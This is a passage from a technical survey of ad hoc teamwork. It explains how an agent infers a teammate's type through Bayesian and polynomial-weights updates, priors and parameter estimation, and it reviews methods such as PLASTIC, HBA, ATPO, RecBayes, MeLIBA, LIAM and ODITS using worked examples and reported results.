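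Such zeros are easy to produce by accident, because a type learned from records gives probability zero to any action that never appeared in them, unless the designer corrects for this. The simplest protection is a floor, a small minimum probability for every action. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, used one for types that choose among five actions. They added 0.01 to the probability of each action and rescaled, so an action that had probability 1 gets 0.96 and each of the others gets about 0.01. If one type had given the observed action probability 0 and another had given it 1, the first type's probability now falls by a factor of 101 relative to the second's. The first type recovers this the next time their predictions are reversed.

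A prior of zero causes the same problem before play begins. Goel and colleagues avoid it by counting how many times their agent thinks its partner has completed each skill, adding one to every count, and setting the prior in proportion. If there are five skills and the partner has completed one of them three times and another once, the prior is 4/9 for the first, 2/9 for the second and 1/9 for each of the other three. The agent resets its belief using these counts when the partner finishes a skill, so a skill that the last update ruled out becomes possible again.

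### PLASTIC's gentler update

Barrett and colleagues expected all their models of teammates to be somewhat wrong, so they replaced Bayes' rule in PLASTIC with a more forgiving one. The polynomial-weights update treats the probability that a type failed to give to the observed action as its loss and reduces the belief in proportion:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto \bigl[1 - \eta\,\bigl(1 - \pi(a_t \mid H_t, \theta)\bigr)\bigr]\, b_t(\theta), \qquad \eta \le 0.5$$

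The parameter $\eta$ limits how much one action can change the belief. At $\eta = 0.5$, the multiplier is 1 for a type that assigns the action probability 1 and 0.5 for a type that assigns it probability 0, so one action can at most halve a type's probability relative to another's. Setting $\eta$ to 1 recovers Bayes' rule.

Forgiveness slows identification. At $\eta$ = 0.5, a move north in the running example multiplies the belief in type North by 0.85 and the belief in type South by 0.65, which shifts the log-odds by 0.268 instead of 0.847. The agent then needs a net lead of 11 moves to reach 95% belief, which takes 27.5 steps on average instead of 10.

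The milder rule also helps when the likelihoods are rough estimates. In robot soccer, PLASTIC stores past situations instead of action probabilities. For each past team, it finds the stored situation closest to the current one, compares what happened next in the two situations, and turns the differences into a probability by assuming normally distributed noise. The update tolerates a few bad estimates, though Barrett and colleagues warn that frequent ones can overwhelm it. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) uses the same update, also with a loss calculated from the next state.

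### The gentler update can choose the wrong type

Barrett and colleagues write that polynomial weights will converge to the true model if it is among the candidates. This fails in the running example once Always North joins types North and South as a candidate. The teammate is of type North, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The table gives each candidate's multiplier for a move in each direction and its average log multiplier, weighted by how often the teammate moves each way.

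| Candidate | After a move north | After a move south | Average log-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (true) | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.243 |
| South | 0.65 | 0.85 | −0.350 |
| Always North | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.208 |

Always North has the lowest loss, so the agent's belief in it grows. After 70 moves north and 30 south, the agent gives it odds of 33 to 1 over the true type, even though Always North rules out moving south. Bayes' rule would have eliminated it at the first move south. Lowering $\eta$ doesn't help, because in this example the true type ends up with the higher belief only if $\eta$ is above about 0.72, which is outside the permitted range.

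The linear loss causes this. The next table shows the average loss of a type that assigns probability $q$ to north when the teammate moves north 70% of the time.

| Probability $q$ of north | Linear loss, $1 - \pi$ | Logarithmic loss, $-\ln \pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

The linear loss keeps falling as the type assigns more probability to the likelier direction, so it rewards overconfidence. The logarithmic loss, which Bayes' rule uses implicitly, is lowest when the type's probability is correct. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities, a condition that the logarithmic score meets and the linear score does not.

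Barrett and colleagues credit their guarantee to research on regret minimisation, which studies how close an algorithm's total loss can stay to that of the best single option in hindsight. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove the following bound for polynomial weights with $N$ options and any $\eta$ up to 0.5:

$$L_{\text{PW}} \le L_k + \eta\, Q_k + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} \quad \text{for every option } k$$

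$L_{\text{PW}}$ is the algorithm's total loss, $L_k$ is the total loss of option $k$, and $Q_k$ is the sum of that option's squared losses. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary, which makes it attractive when every model is wrong. But it compares the algorithm with whichever option has the lowest loss, and doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will identify a true model. Over the 100 moves above, type North has a total loss of 42 and Always North has 30, so an agent that drifts toward Always North is consistent with the bound.

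In the running example this mistake is harmless, because types North and Always North have the same best response, but elsewhere it can substantially lower the agent's payoff. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first section's table, and the teammate plays b0 half the time and b1 and b2 a quarter of the time each. The best response is a2, which earns 18.25 on average. If the candidates are this true type and one that always plays b0, polynomial weights at $\eta$ = 0.5 favours the second, with an average log-factor of −0.347 against −0.379. The agent would then play a0 and earn 12.75 on average.

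The update may still have worked well for PLASTIC. The teams the agent faced were usually missing from its candidate set, and it needed a model good enough to plan with. Barrett and colleagues say that informal tests favored this update over Bayes' rule, but they give no figures.

An agent can tolerate mistakes without favouring overconfident types by keeping Bayes' rule and setting a floor on the probability each type gives any action. If Always North gives 0.99 to north and 0.01 to south, the true type gains an average of 0.78 in log belief on it per step. The agent can also use a bounded loss that is proper, such as squared error. With two actions this is $(1-\pi)^2$, which averages 0.21 for type North and 0.30 for Always North. If the agent multiplies each belief by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ with $\eta$ = 0.5, one move can reduce the belief in a type by at most a factor of 1.65.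 The true type still gains on average, but slowly, at only 0.08 per step on type South. The floor is the better choice when the candidates are roughly right and time is short.

### Product, sum and correlated posteriors

Bayes' rule as given above multiplies together the likelihoods of all the moves so far. Albrecht and colleagues call the result the product posterior and compare it with two other ways of combining the same numbers. The sum posterior adds the likelihoods, and it is meant for teammates whose type changes at random during play:

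$$L_{\text{product}}(\theta) = \prod_{\tau < t} \pi(a_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{sum}}(\theta) = \sum_{\tau < t} \pi(a_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta)$$

In both cases the agent multiplies the result by the prior and rescales.

The product posterior is undefined for the earlier teammate that switches at random between always playing A and always playing B. If that teammate draws one of the two types with equal probability before every step, the beliefs under the sum posterior settle at the true frequencies of 50% each, because each A adds one to the first type's sum and each B adds one to the second's.

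The sum posterior fails on a simpler problem. Suppose the teammate always plays A, and the candidates are a type that always plays A and a type that plays A or B with equal probability. Under the product posterior, each A doubles the odds of the correct type, and the belief in that type passes 95% after five moves. Under the sum posterior, each A adds 1 to the correct type's score and 0.5 to the other's, so the belief in the correct type stays at two thirds however many moves are observed.

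The running example shows the same weakness. With a North teammate, the sum for type North grows on average by 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per step and the sum for type South by 0.42, so in the long run the agent would be only about 58% sure of the true type. If Always North were also a candidate, it would receive 41% of the belief and the true type 34%. Adding up probabilities is a linear score, so it has the same bias toward overconfident types as PLASTIC's update.

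Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the right frequencies if average overlap and average stochasticity both fall to zero as play goes on. Average overlap measures how much different types give probability to the same actions, and average stochasticity measures how random the types are. The two types in the running example have an overlap of 0.5 and a stochasticity of 0.6. Albrecht and colleagues argue that both conditions are reasonable in practice, because many learning agents explore at random early on and then become more predictable, and because designers should avoid overlapping types anyway, as they are redundant. This argument suits software agents that settle down, but not a teammate like the one in the running example, whose moves stay noisy throughout.

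A further problem comes with more than one teammate. Suppose two teammates draw new types at every step, but always opposite ones, so that one plays A whenever the other plays B. The sum posterior tracks each teammate separately and finds that each plays A half the time. It therefore gives 25% to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur. The correlated posterior keeps one belief for each combination of types:

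$$b_t(\theta_1, \theta_2) \propto b_0(\theta_1, \theta_2) \sum_{\tau < t} \pi(a^1_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta_1)\; \pi(a^2_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta_2)$$

Each step adds weight to a combination of types only if both types fit what the two teammates did, so the combinations that never occur stay at zero and the other two approach 50% each. The correlated posterior needs the same two conditions as the sum posterior and takes more computation. The table compares all three for $m$ teammates with $k$ candidate types each.

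| | Product | Sum | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teammate that always plays A | Correct | Stuck at 67% | Stuck at 67% |
| One teammate that draws a new type at every step | Undefined | Correct | Correct |
| Two teammates that always draw opposite types | Undefined | 25% for each combination | Correct |
| Beliefs to store | $m \times k$ | $m \times k$ | $k^m$ |
| With 5 teammates and 10 types | 50 | 50 | 100,000 |

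The agent can save much of the computing time by calculating the probability of each teammate's action under each type only once and reusing the result in every combination. It still has to store all the combinations.

Beliefs about one partner can be correlated too. Tisnikar and colleagues keep a separate probability for each of a partner's capabilities, which discards any correlation between them. Suppose a partner fails at an action that requires two capabilities, each of which had an independent 50% chance of being present. The partner may have only the first, only the second, or neither, each with probability one third, so each capability now has a one-third chance of being present. Multiplying these separate probabilities gives a 1/9 chance that the partner has both, which the failure has ruled out.

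For a teammate with one fixed type, the product posterior is the right choice. The other two posteriors work only when types are nearly deterministic and seldom overlap, so they don't suit most noisy teammates. The product posterior responds slowly when a teammate changes type once and then keeps the new one. The remedy is to discount old evidence, which the sum posterior doesn't do, because it gives the first move as much weight as the latest.

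### What the prior changes

In the running example, the prior only sets the starting point of the log-odds. An agent that begins 80% sure of the correct type needs a net lead of two moves to reach 95%, which takes 5 steps on average. One that begins 80% sure of the wrong type needs a net lead of six moves, which takes 15 steps on average. After that the prior hardly matters, which might suggest that a designer can give every type the same prior.

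Albrecht and colleagues tested that idea in the 78 two-player games for which they had generated types automatically. HBA received the other player's true type and nine randomly generated ones. They compared ten ways of setting the prior, playing each game ten times against each of three opponents. One opponent was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The other two were learners that adapted to HBA's past actions and played for 10,000 rounds.

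HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20, but the choice of prior still had a significant effect on its long-term payoffs for every kind of type and opponent. Albrecht and colleagues trace this to the first few moves. Different priors can lead HBA to open differently, and the other player adapts to that opening, which can lead to different patterns of play that persist after HBA has identified the type. An agent that plans far enough ahead can recognize that its opening was poor and steer the other player toward something better. Planning further ahead, but not far enough to do this, sometimes increased the prior's effect, because it revealed differences between types that a short-sighted agent would have ignored.

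Some priors had consistent effects. The utility prior favours types against which HBA could earn a lot:

$$b_0(\theta) \propto U(\theta)^{10}$$

Here $U(\theta)$ is HBA's expected payoff over five rounds if it plays its best against type $\theta$. A type with $U(\theta) = 20$ gets almost 18 times the prior probability of a type with $U(\theta) = 15$. This prior consistently gave HBA higher payoffs than a uniform one. A version based on the other player's payoffs, called the Stackelberg prior, consistently raised that player's payoffs, the total payoff and the fairness of the outcome. A prior that put nearly all the probability on a random half of the types made no consistent difference, so concentrating the prior on fewer types was not enough to explain the gains.

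They interpret the utility prior as a kind of optimism. HBA starts by playing as if the other player were a profitable partner, and its beliefs adjust within a few rounds if that assumption is wrong. This is encouraging for ad hoc teamwork, because the utility and Stackelberg priors would be identical if teammates shared every payoff. But the games had only two actions per player, and the players' interests conflicted in 57 of the 78. Starting optimistically could also do much more harm in a task like the hunting game, where a wrong capture is permanent.

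### Parameters inside a type

A type often has adjustable settings, such as how far a robot can see or how reliably a hunter moves toward its prey. Wrong settings distort the belief about the type itself. Suppose the designer of the running example assumes that each type moves toward its own prey with probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. Each move then shifts the log-odds by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so a net lead of two moves produces a belief of 98.8% when the correct belief is 84%. An agent that commits at that point will choose the wrong prey in about 15% of runs, although its belief implies an error rate of about 1%.

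Listing a separate type for every parameter setting quickly becomes impractical, since a type with three parameters of ten values each would become a thousand types. Albrecht and Stone instead keep one copy of each type with a current estimate of its parameters. After each observed action, their method works as follows.

1. The agent selects one or more types whose estimates it will revise.
2. It calculates new parameter estimates for those types and leaves the others alone.
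3. If a type has a memory that depends on its parameters, the agent adjusts the memory to match the new estimate. A learning teammate's record of which actions have paid off, for example, depends on its learning rate, so the agent may have to replay the whole history.
4. The agent updates its belief over all types by Bayes' rule, using their current estimates.

A wrong estimate might give probability zero to an action that the true type could well take, which would eliminate the true type before the agent could correct the estimate. Albrecht and Stone's types have the floor described earlier to prevent this.

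One study compared three ways to estimate the parameters. Gradient ascent moves the estimate in the direction that would have made the latest action more probable. Approximate Bayesian updating represents the probability distribution over each parameter's possible values as a polynomial. It multiplies this by a second polynomial, fitted to the likelihood at five points, and then fits a new polynomial to the product. Global optimisation searches for the values that best explain the entire history, trying a limited number of settings at each step, usually ten.

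Gradient ascent keeps only its current estimate from earlier actions. If it estimated the reliability of type North with steps of a fixed size, each move north would raise the estimate and each move south would lower it by the same amount. Because 70% of the moves are north, the estimate would climb toward 1 instead of settling near 0.7. The linear score is again the cause, and following the gradient of the log probability would avoid the problem.

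The experiments used a foraging game in which agents of different skill levels must join forces to pick up items. Of the four teammate types, two chose their own targets and two followed other agents. Each type's skill level and the radius and angle of its field of view were unknown. In a 10×10 world with one teammate, an agent that knew the true type's parameters collected all the items within 100 steps in 98% of 500 games, compared with 71% for an agent that used fixed random values. In a 15×15 world with two teammates and 150 steps, the rates were 79% and 41%. Random values often made the candidate set critical, so the agent got stuck.

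All three estimation methods left the agent far less sure of the true type than it would have been with the correct parameters. The beliefs below come from runs in the smaller world in which the agent revised every type at each step.

| Parameter estimates | Average final belief in the true type | Seconds per update of one type |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the true type | 0.975 | – |
| Global optimisation, 10 settings tried | 0.482 | about 1 |
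| Approximate Bayesian updating | 0.401 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.313 | 0.03 |
| Random and never revised | 0.314 | – |

Global optimisation also completed the most games, although its individual estimates were less accurate on average than those of approximate Bayesian updating. It found the right combination of values more often than the other two methods, which estimated each parameter separately. Trying 50 settings instead of 10 raised the final belief in the true type to 0.574. Albrecht and Stone considered approximate Bayesian updating the best compromise between results and computing time.

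Revising the estimates for one type per step worked about as well as revising them for all four and took a quarter of the time. But when the agent picked types in proportion to its current belief, it tended to fix on an early favourite and neglect the rest, including the true one. It usually did better when it favoured the types whose estimates had been changing most and occasionally tried the others.

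By the end of a game, every method placed more than 90% of its belief on a single type on average, but all the methods that had to estimate the true type's parameters placed less than 60% on the true type on average. The agents were therefore often nearly certain of a wrong type. Estimating parameters also removes the theoretical guarantee that predictions of all future play become correct, because the candidate types keep changing. Albrecht and Stone show that keeping a full probability distribution over a parameter would not restore this guarantee. They consider it stricter than practice requires, and note that in a simple case with one unknown action probability, approximate Bayesian updating and global optimisation would both still reach the correct value.

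## Inferring the strategy when actions or states are hidden

Every update so far has used the probability of an action that the ad hoc agent saw, in a situation that it knew. Often the agent neither sees the action nor knows the full situation. It may see only the effects of the teammate's action, or only the part of the world around itself. It then has to compute the probability of its own observations under each type by summing over the possible actions and states that it could not see.

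### Likelihoods with something missing

Suppose the agent sees the state but not the teammate's action. For each type, it adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led to the new state:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^{\text{own}}_t, \theta) = \sum_{a} \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^{\text{own}}_t, a)\; \pi(a \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The agent loses no information if every action leaves its own trace, as in the running example, where the teammate's new position reveals its move. It loses information when different actions can leave the same trace. Suppose a poor camera reports the teammate's direction correctly only 75% of the time. A report of north then has probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6 under type North and 0.4 under type South, and the information per step falls from 0.339 to 0.081. To reach a 95% belief, the agent needs eight more reports of one direction than the other,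 which takes 40 steps on average instead of 10.

The agent may also see the action but not everything the teammate based it on. Suppose a fallen tree sometimes blocks the way north, and only the teammate can see it. A North teammate that finds its way blocked starts a detour by moving south with probability 0.9. If the agent puts the chance of a tree at 25%, a move south has probability 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45 under type North. The move then divides the odds of type North by 1.6 instead of 2.3, so it is weaker evidence against that type.

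The same move also changes the agent's belief about the tree. If the teammate is type North, the chance of a tree rises to 50%, because a detour would explain the move. If the teammate is type South, the chance stays at 25%, because a South teammate ignores the tree. The agent therefore needs a belief about the state for each type, as well as a belief about the type. Goel and colleagues use their agent's own observations in place of the partner's, which avoids summing over what the partner might have seen. This is reasonable only if the two see much the same things.

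### ATPO: a complete model for each hypothesis

*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) handles both hidden states and hidden actions with one algorithm, ATPO. The ad hoc agent never observes the full state, its teammates' actions or any payoff. It has a model of each of $K$ combinations of task and team behaviour, and knows only that its team follows one of them.

Each model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard description of a task in which an agent acts on incomplete observations. It gives the probability $P_k(y \mid x, a)$ that the state changes from $x$ to $y$ when the agent does $a$, and the probability $O_k(z \mid y, a)$ that the agent then observes $z$. The designer has summed over the teammates' actions in advance, so $P_k$ already includes the effect of their policy. Teammates with different policies therefore appear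 to the agent as different transition probabilities.

At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $z_{t+1}$.
2. For each model, it uses its current state belief $b_{k,t}$ to calculate how probable that observation was:

$$\ell_k = \sum_{x,y} O_k(z_{t+1} \mid y, a_t)\, P_k(y \mid x, a_t)\, b_{k,t}(x)$$

3. It multiplies its belief in each model by $\ell_k$ and rescales, exactly as in the basic update.
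4. It updates the state belief inside each model:

$$b_{k,t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{\ell_k}\, O_k(z_{t+1} \mid y, a_t) \sum_x P_k(y \mid x, a_t)\, b_{k,t}(x)$$

The published formula for the third step also includes the probability of the agent's own action. This probability depends only on the agent's history, so it is the same for every model and cancels.

In a two-state version of the running example, the teammate is in either the north or the south half of the grid, and the agent's only sensor reports the correct half 80% of the time. A North teammate stays in the north half with probability 0.9 and moves there from the south half with probability 0.5. A South teammate has the same probabilities with the halves swapped. At the start, both types and both halves are equally likely.

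Before the first reading, the teammate is in the north half with probability 0.7 under type North and 0.3 under type South. The table shows what happens when the sensor reports north twice.

| | Type North | Type South |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first reading | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Belief in the type | 62% | 38% |
| Chance that the teammate is in the north half, given the type | 90% | 63% |
| Probability of the second reading | 0.72 | 0.41 |
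| Belief in the type | 74% | 26% |

An agent that averaged the two state beliefs into a single figure of 80% would put type North at 71% after the second reading. The order of the readings also matters. North followed by south would have dropped the belief in type North to 44%, whereas south followed by north would have given 56%. In the original example, the two moves would have cancelled. Here, an apparent departure from the north half is stronger evidence against type North than a single reading of south at the start, because a North teammate rarely leaves.

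### How well ATPO identified its teams

Ribeiro and colleagues built 70 POMDPs in 11 domains, including grid navigation, hunting prey, Overcooked and a robot helping a person secure an abandoned power plant. In each of 32 trials per domain, the agent met one randomly chosen combination of task and team. The table compares the average payoffs in seven domains of ATPO, an agent that had the same limited view but knew the correct model, and an agent that followed the prepared policy of a randomly chosen model at every step.

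| Domain | What differed between models | Correct model known | ATPO | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | Task | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 |
| Pentagon map | Task | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 |
| Hunting | Task and teammate | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 |
| Hunting | Teammate | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| Overcooked | Teammate | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 |
| MIT map | Task | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| NTU map | Task | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.3 |

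Inference helped a great deal in the first three rows and not at all in the last three, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe ATPO as better than random selection throughout. On the two maps, the prepared policies were probably so alike that choosing the wrong one did no harm. In Overcooked, the payoffs varied so much between trials that the gap between ATPO and random selection means little. The two domains in which only the teammate's behaviour differed test strategy inference most directly, and ATPO gained five points in one and none in the other. Most of the evidence for ATPO therefore concerns teammates with different goals, such as the two prey in the running example, rather than teammates who pursue the same goal in different ways.

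ATPO's published summary scores, from 84% to 99.7%, make it look uniformly strong because zero on the scale is the performance of an agent that acts at random. On that scale, random model selection scores 87% in Overcooked, three points above ATPO.

On average, the correct model became the most likely one after about 5 steps, and its probability reached about 70% after 10 steps and about 90% after 20. In the hardest domains, it took 10 to 15 steps to become the most likely. When Ribeiro and colleagues increased the number of models in the open grid from 2 to 32, performance declined slightly but stayed above 70% of the possible range.

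Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, also prove a limit on how much payoff ATPO can give up while it is still uncertain. If $k^*$ is the true model, $R$ the largest payoff per step and $\gamma$ the discount on future payoffs, the total loss over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{T}}\, \sum_{t} -\ln p_t(k^*) \;+\; \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}}\; \frac{R^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

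The first term is small if the agent quickly comes to believe the true model. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.95, the second term is 2,000 over 50 steps, but even an agent that did everything wrong could lose at most 1,000 in that time. The bound is informative only after 200 steps, and the trials lasted 50 to 85 steps.

The main obstacle to using ATPO is building and solving its models. Someone has to write down every transition and observation probability, and a program must then compute a policy for each model. The computation took less than a minute for the power plant, which has about 100 states, but almost 12 hours per model for the largest map, which has 4,831.

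### RecBayes: a classifier in place of the models

Ribeiro and colleagues removed that obstacle in RecBayes by training a neural network to output the belief directly. The method needs no table of probabilities, and it doesn't require access to the full state or the teammates' actions at any stage.

1. The agent practises with each known combination of team and task and learns a policy for it by reinforcement learning, from its own observations. It saves its actions and observations from every episode, labelled with the combination.
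2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, learns to predict the label from an episode.
3. In a new episode, the network receives the agent's latest action and observation and outputs a probability for each combination. The agent combines its stored policies in those proportions.

Training minimizes the logarithmic loss from the previous section, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. This loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct, so a perfectly trained network would output the Bayesian posterior, with each combination's share of the training data as its prior.

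The test domains were a hunting game and a foraging game in which agents gather apples. Their worlds ranged from 7×7 cells, with 117,649 states, to 10×10 cells, with 970,200. The agent saw a 5×5 area around itself in five layers, such as one for walls and one for each of the other agents. These 125 on-off values allow $2^{125}$ observations, far too many to list in a table. Teams followed one of three strategies, and tasks differed in which side each member had to approach a target from.

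Ribeiro and colleagues report that the classifier eventually identified every team and task correctly. They plot the belief over time but give no accuracy figure, so readers have to judge how much slow or mistaken identification hurt performance from the number of steps per episode. The next table gives the step counts for the 10×10 worlds, with policies trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

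| What the agent had to identify | Combination known | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: the team | 15.7 | 19.3 | 230.2 |
| Foraging: the task | 33.7 | 66.5 | 411.8 |
| Hunting: the team | 31.8 | 32.7 | 271.1 |
| Hunting: the task | 17.5 | 78.7 | 457.7 |

Not knowing the team slowed the agent little, but not knowing the task made it take two to four and a half times as long. This slowdown is hard to see in the overall scores. On a scale from random actions to an original team member, RecBayes scored at least 0.90 in 10 of 12 cases with PPO and in 11 of 12 with a second algorithm, and the hunting agent that took 78.7 steps instead of 17.5 still scored 0.85. The classifier recognised tasks sooner than teams, so slow identification alone does not explain the delay. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that certainty about the task matters more than certainty about the team.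 The same response may suit several team strategies, but an agent that waits on the wrong side of its prey gets in the way.

ATPO's explicit models have three advantages over RecBayes's classifier. ATPO calculates the probability of each observation under each model, so if all of these probabilities stay low, the agent has a sign that no model fits. A classifier's outputs always add up to one, so it can confidently assign an unfamiliar teammate to a known team, and RecBayes is designed only for known teams. A designer can add a model to ATPO without changing the others, but has to retrain the classifier to include another team. ATPO's state beliefs also estimate where the unseen teammate is, while the classifier outputs only a label.

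The way RecBayes collects its data may create another weakness. In each training episode, the agent followed the policy it was learning for that particular combination, so its own actions are a clue to the label, and a classifier that receives them can come to rely on that clue. In a new episode, if the agent starts to favour one team, it could act as it did with that team in training, and the classifier could then take those actions as further evidence for that team. ATPO avoids this because the agent's own action cancels out of the update. A designer could remove the clue by recording all the classifier's training episodes with one common policy.

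### Encoders for types that nobody has listed

ATPO and RecBayes both need a list of combinations, but an encoder does not. An encoder is a network that turns the recent history into a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, which replaces the type. A second network, the decoder, predicts the partner's actions from $z$. If its predictions are good, $z$ must contain what distinguishes this partner from others. The agent's policy takes $z$ and the agent's own observation as input.

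A standard way to train such a pair is the variational objective. The encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z)$ over latent vectors, not a single one, and training makes the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

$$\ln \Pr(a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\bigl[\ln \pi(a \mid s, z)\bigr] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards the encoder for choosing values of $z$ that make the partner's action probable. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior $p(z)$, penalizes the encoder for departing from that prior.

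The running example shows why this leads to Bayesian beliefs. Suppose the teammate's type $z$ has a 50/50 prior and the teammate moves north once. The table gives the scores of four possible beliefs about $z$.

| Belief in type North | Prediction term | Divergence from the prior | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.780 | 0 | −0.780 |
| 70% | −0.611 | 0.082 | −0.693 |
| 90% | −0.441 | 0.368 | −0.809 |
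| 100% | −0.357 | 0.693 | −1.050 |

The objective is highest when the belief is 70%, the value given by Bayes' rule. There it equals ln 0.5, the logarithm of the action's overall probability. For any other belief, it is lower by exactly the divergence between that belief and the Bayesian one. A network trained on this objective therefore learns to approximate Bayes' rule, even when $z$ is continuous and the sum cannot be computed.

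Three systems from 2020 to 2022 established the approach, and they differ mainly in what the encoder is allowed to see.

| System | Input to the encoder during play | What training makes $z$ predict |
|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | The full state and everyone's actions | The partner's future actions |
| LIAM | The agent's own observations and actions | The partner's current observation and action |
| ODITS | The agent's own observations, actions and payoffs | The output of a second encoder that sees everything |

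MeLIBA, introduced in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), follows the objective most closely. It uses the belief from each step as the prior for the next, as Bayes' rule does. It divides $z$ into a part for the partner's lasting character and a part that can change at every step, so the model can represent a partner that reacts to events. The policy receives the mean and variance of the belief, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the belief is.

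They tested the division in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. The three opponents swerved after the agent had swerved one, two or three times in a row, respectively. Without explicit instruction, MeLIBA's lasting part separated the opponents after one or two rounds, and its changing part counted the swerves. A version without the changing part played worse. In a coin-collecting game whose partners had favourite colours, MeLIBA scored 10.1 points, against 7.7 for a recurrent network trained on payoffs alone and 1.3 for a policy that could not adapt. The version without the changing part scored 10.0 in this game, so the benefit came from learning to predict the partner rather than from the division.

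MeLIBA assumes that nothing is hidden. LIAM, described in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020), makes this assumption only during training, when its decoder learns to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions. Its encoder uses only the agent's own observations and actions, and the decoder is not needed after training.

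In one of the games used to test LIAM, each of two agents must go to the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other's colour, so the two have to signal to each other. In one episode, the agent first mistook its own colour for blue and set off towards the blue landmark. After about ten exchanges, it corrected the mistake from its partner's reactions to its messages and turned towards the red landmark. After 10 steps, LIAM's reconstructions of the agent's own colour and of the partner's action were more than 90% accurate. In all three test games, LIAM's payoffs were closer to those of an agent with access to its partner's observations and actions than to those of a recurrent agent without a partner model. The partners in these tests were the same ten policies used in training, so the results do not show how well LIAM works with unfamiliar partners.

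LIAM's loss contains the prediction error but not the divergence term of the variational objective, and its latent vector is a single point with no measure of uncertainty. Papoudakis and colleagues tried a variational version, which did worse, and they attribute this to the divergence term removing useful information. Other results are mixed. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), which covers teams whose members come and go, found that variational encoders did best in a foraging game and a hunting game, while ordinary ones did best in a navigation game.

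Papoudakis and colleagues also point out that the partner's actions have to affect what the agent observes. Otherwise, each step gives the agent no information about the partner, and $z$ becomes an average over all the partners seen in training, whatever network is used.

ODITS, the method in *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), learns from the team's payoffs instead of the partner's actions. During training, one encoder receives the full state and the teammates' actions, and its output is trained to help predict the team's long-run payoff. A second encoder receives only what the agent will observe during play. A variational loss is meant to maximize the information its output shares with the first encoder's output.

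This loss is hard to justify as they state it. It is supposed to increase the information that the two outputs share given the agent's local observations, but the second encoder computes its output from those observations alone, so that quantity is always zero. The loss may still help by pulling the second output towards a prediction made from the first. Removing it lowered the scores in both scenarios where they tried this.

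Gu and colleagues trained the ODITS agent with eight teammate policies and tested it with seven others. It did better than PLASTIC and two other type-based methods in all six scenarios of a hunting game and a firefighting game. The comparison favours ODITS somewhat, because the other three methods were designed for agents that see everything and here received only partial observations. All 15 policies also came from the same pool of trained agents, so the test did not include a new kind of teammate.

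### When a separate encoder is worth having

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, gives a less favourable picture in a larger comparison of LIAM and MeLIBA with plain PPO. Every method had the same amount of training and a search over up to 140 settings, and the final scores came from five runs with teammates the agent had not met. The three methods did about equally well in two foraging worlds. Both encoders scored markedly lower than PPO in a small version of the card game Hanabi. MeLIBA was clearly better than the other two methods in both Overcooked kitchens, and LIAM beat PPO in one of them.

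*JaxAHT*'s explanation is that partners in Overcooked take complementary roles, such as fetching onions or delivering soup, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to the next. Where the best response changes little, predicting the partner is an extra task that can interfere with learning to earn payoffs. This fits the general rule that an agent only needs to distinguish types whose best responses differ.

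An agent can model its partner without an encoder. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents on payoffs alone in Overcooked, with partners that were fast at some jobs and slow at others. They then used a linear classifier to predict each partner's speeds from the agent's memory. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of an episode and rose as the agent watched its partner.

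The memory held this information mainly when the agent could decide which job its partner did. Agents without that power had nothing to gain from knowing about their partners and stored much less about them, even less than agents that had trained with only one partner.

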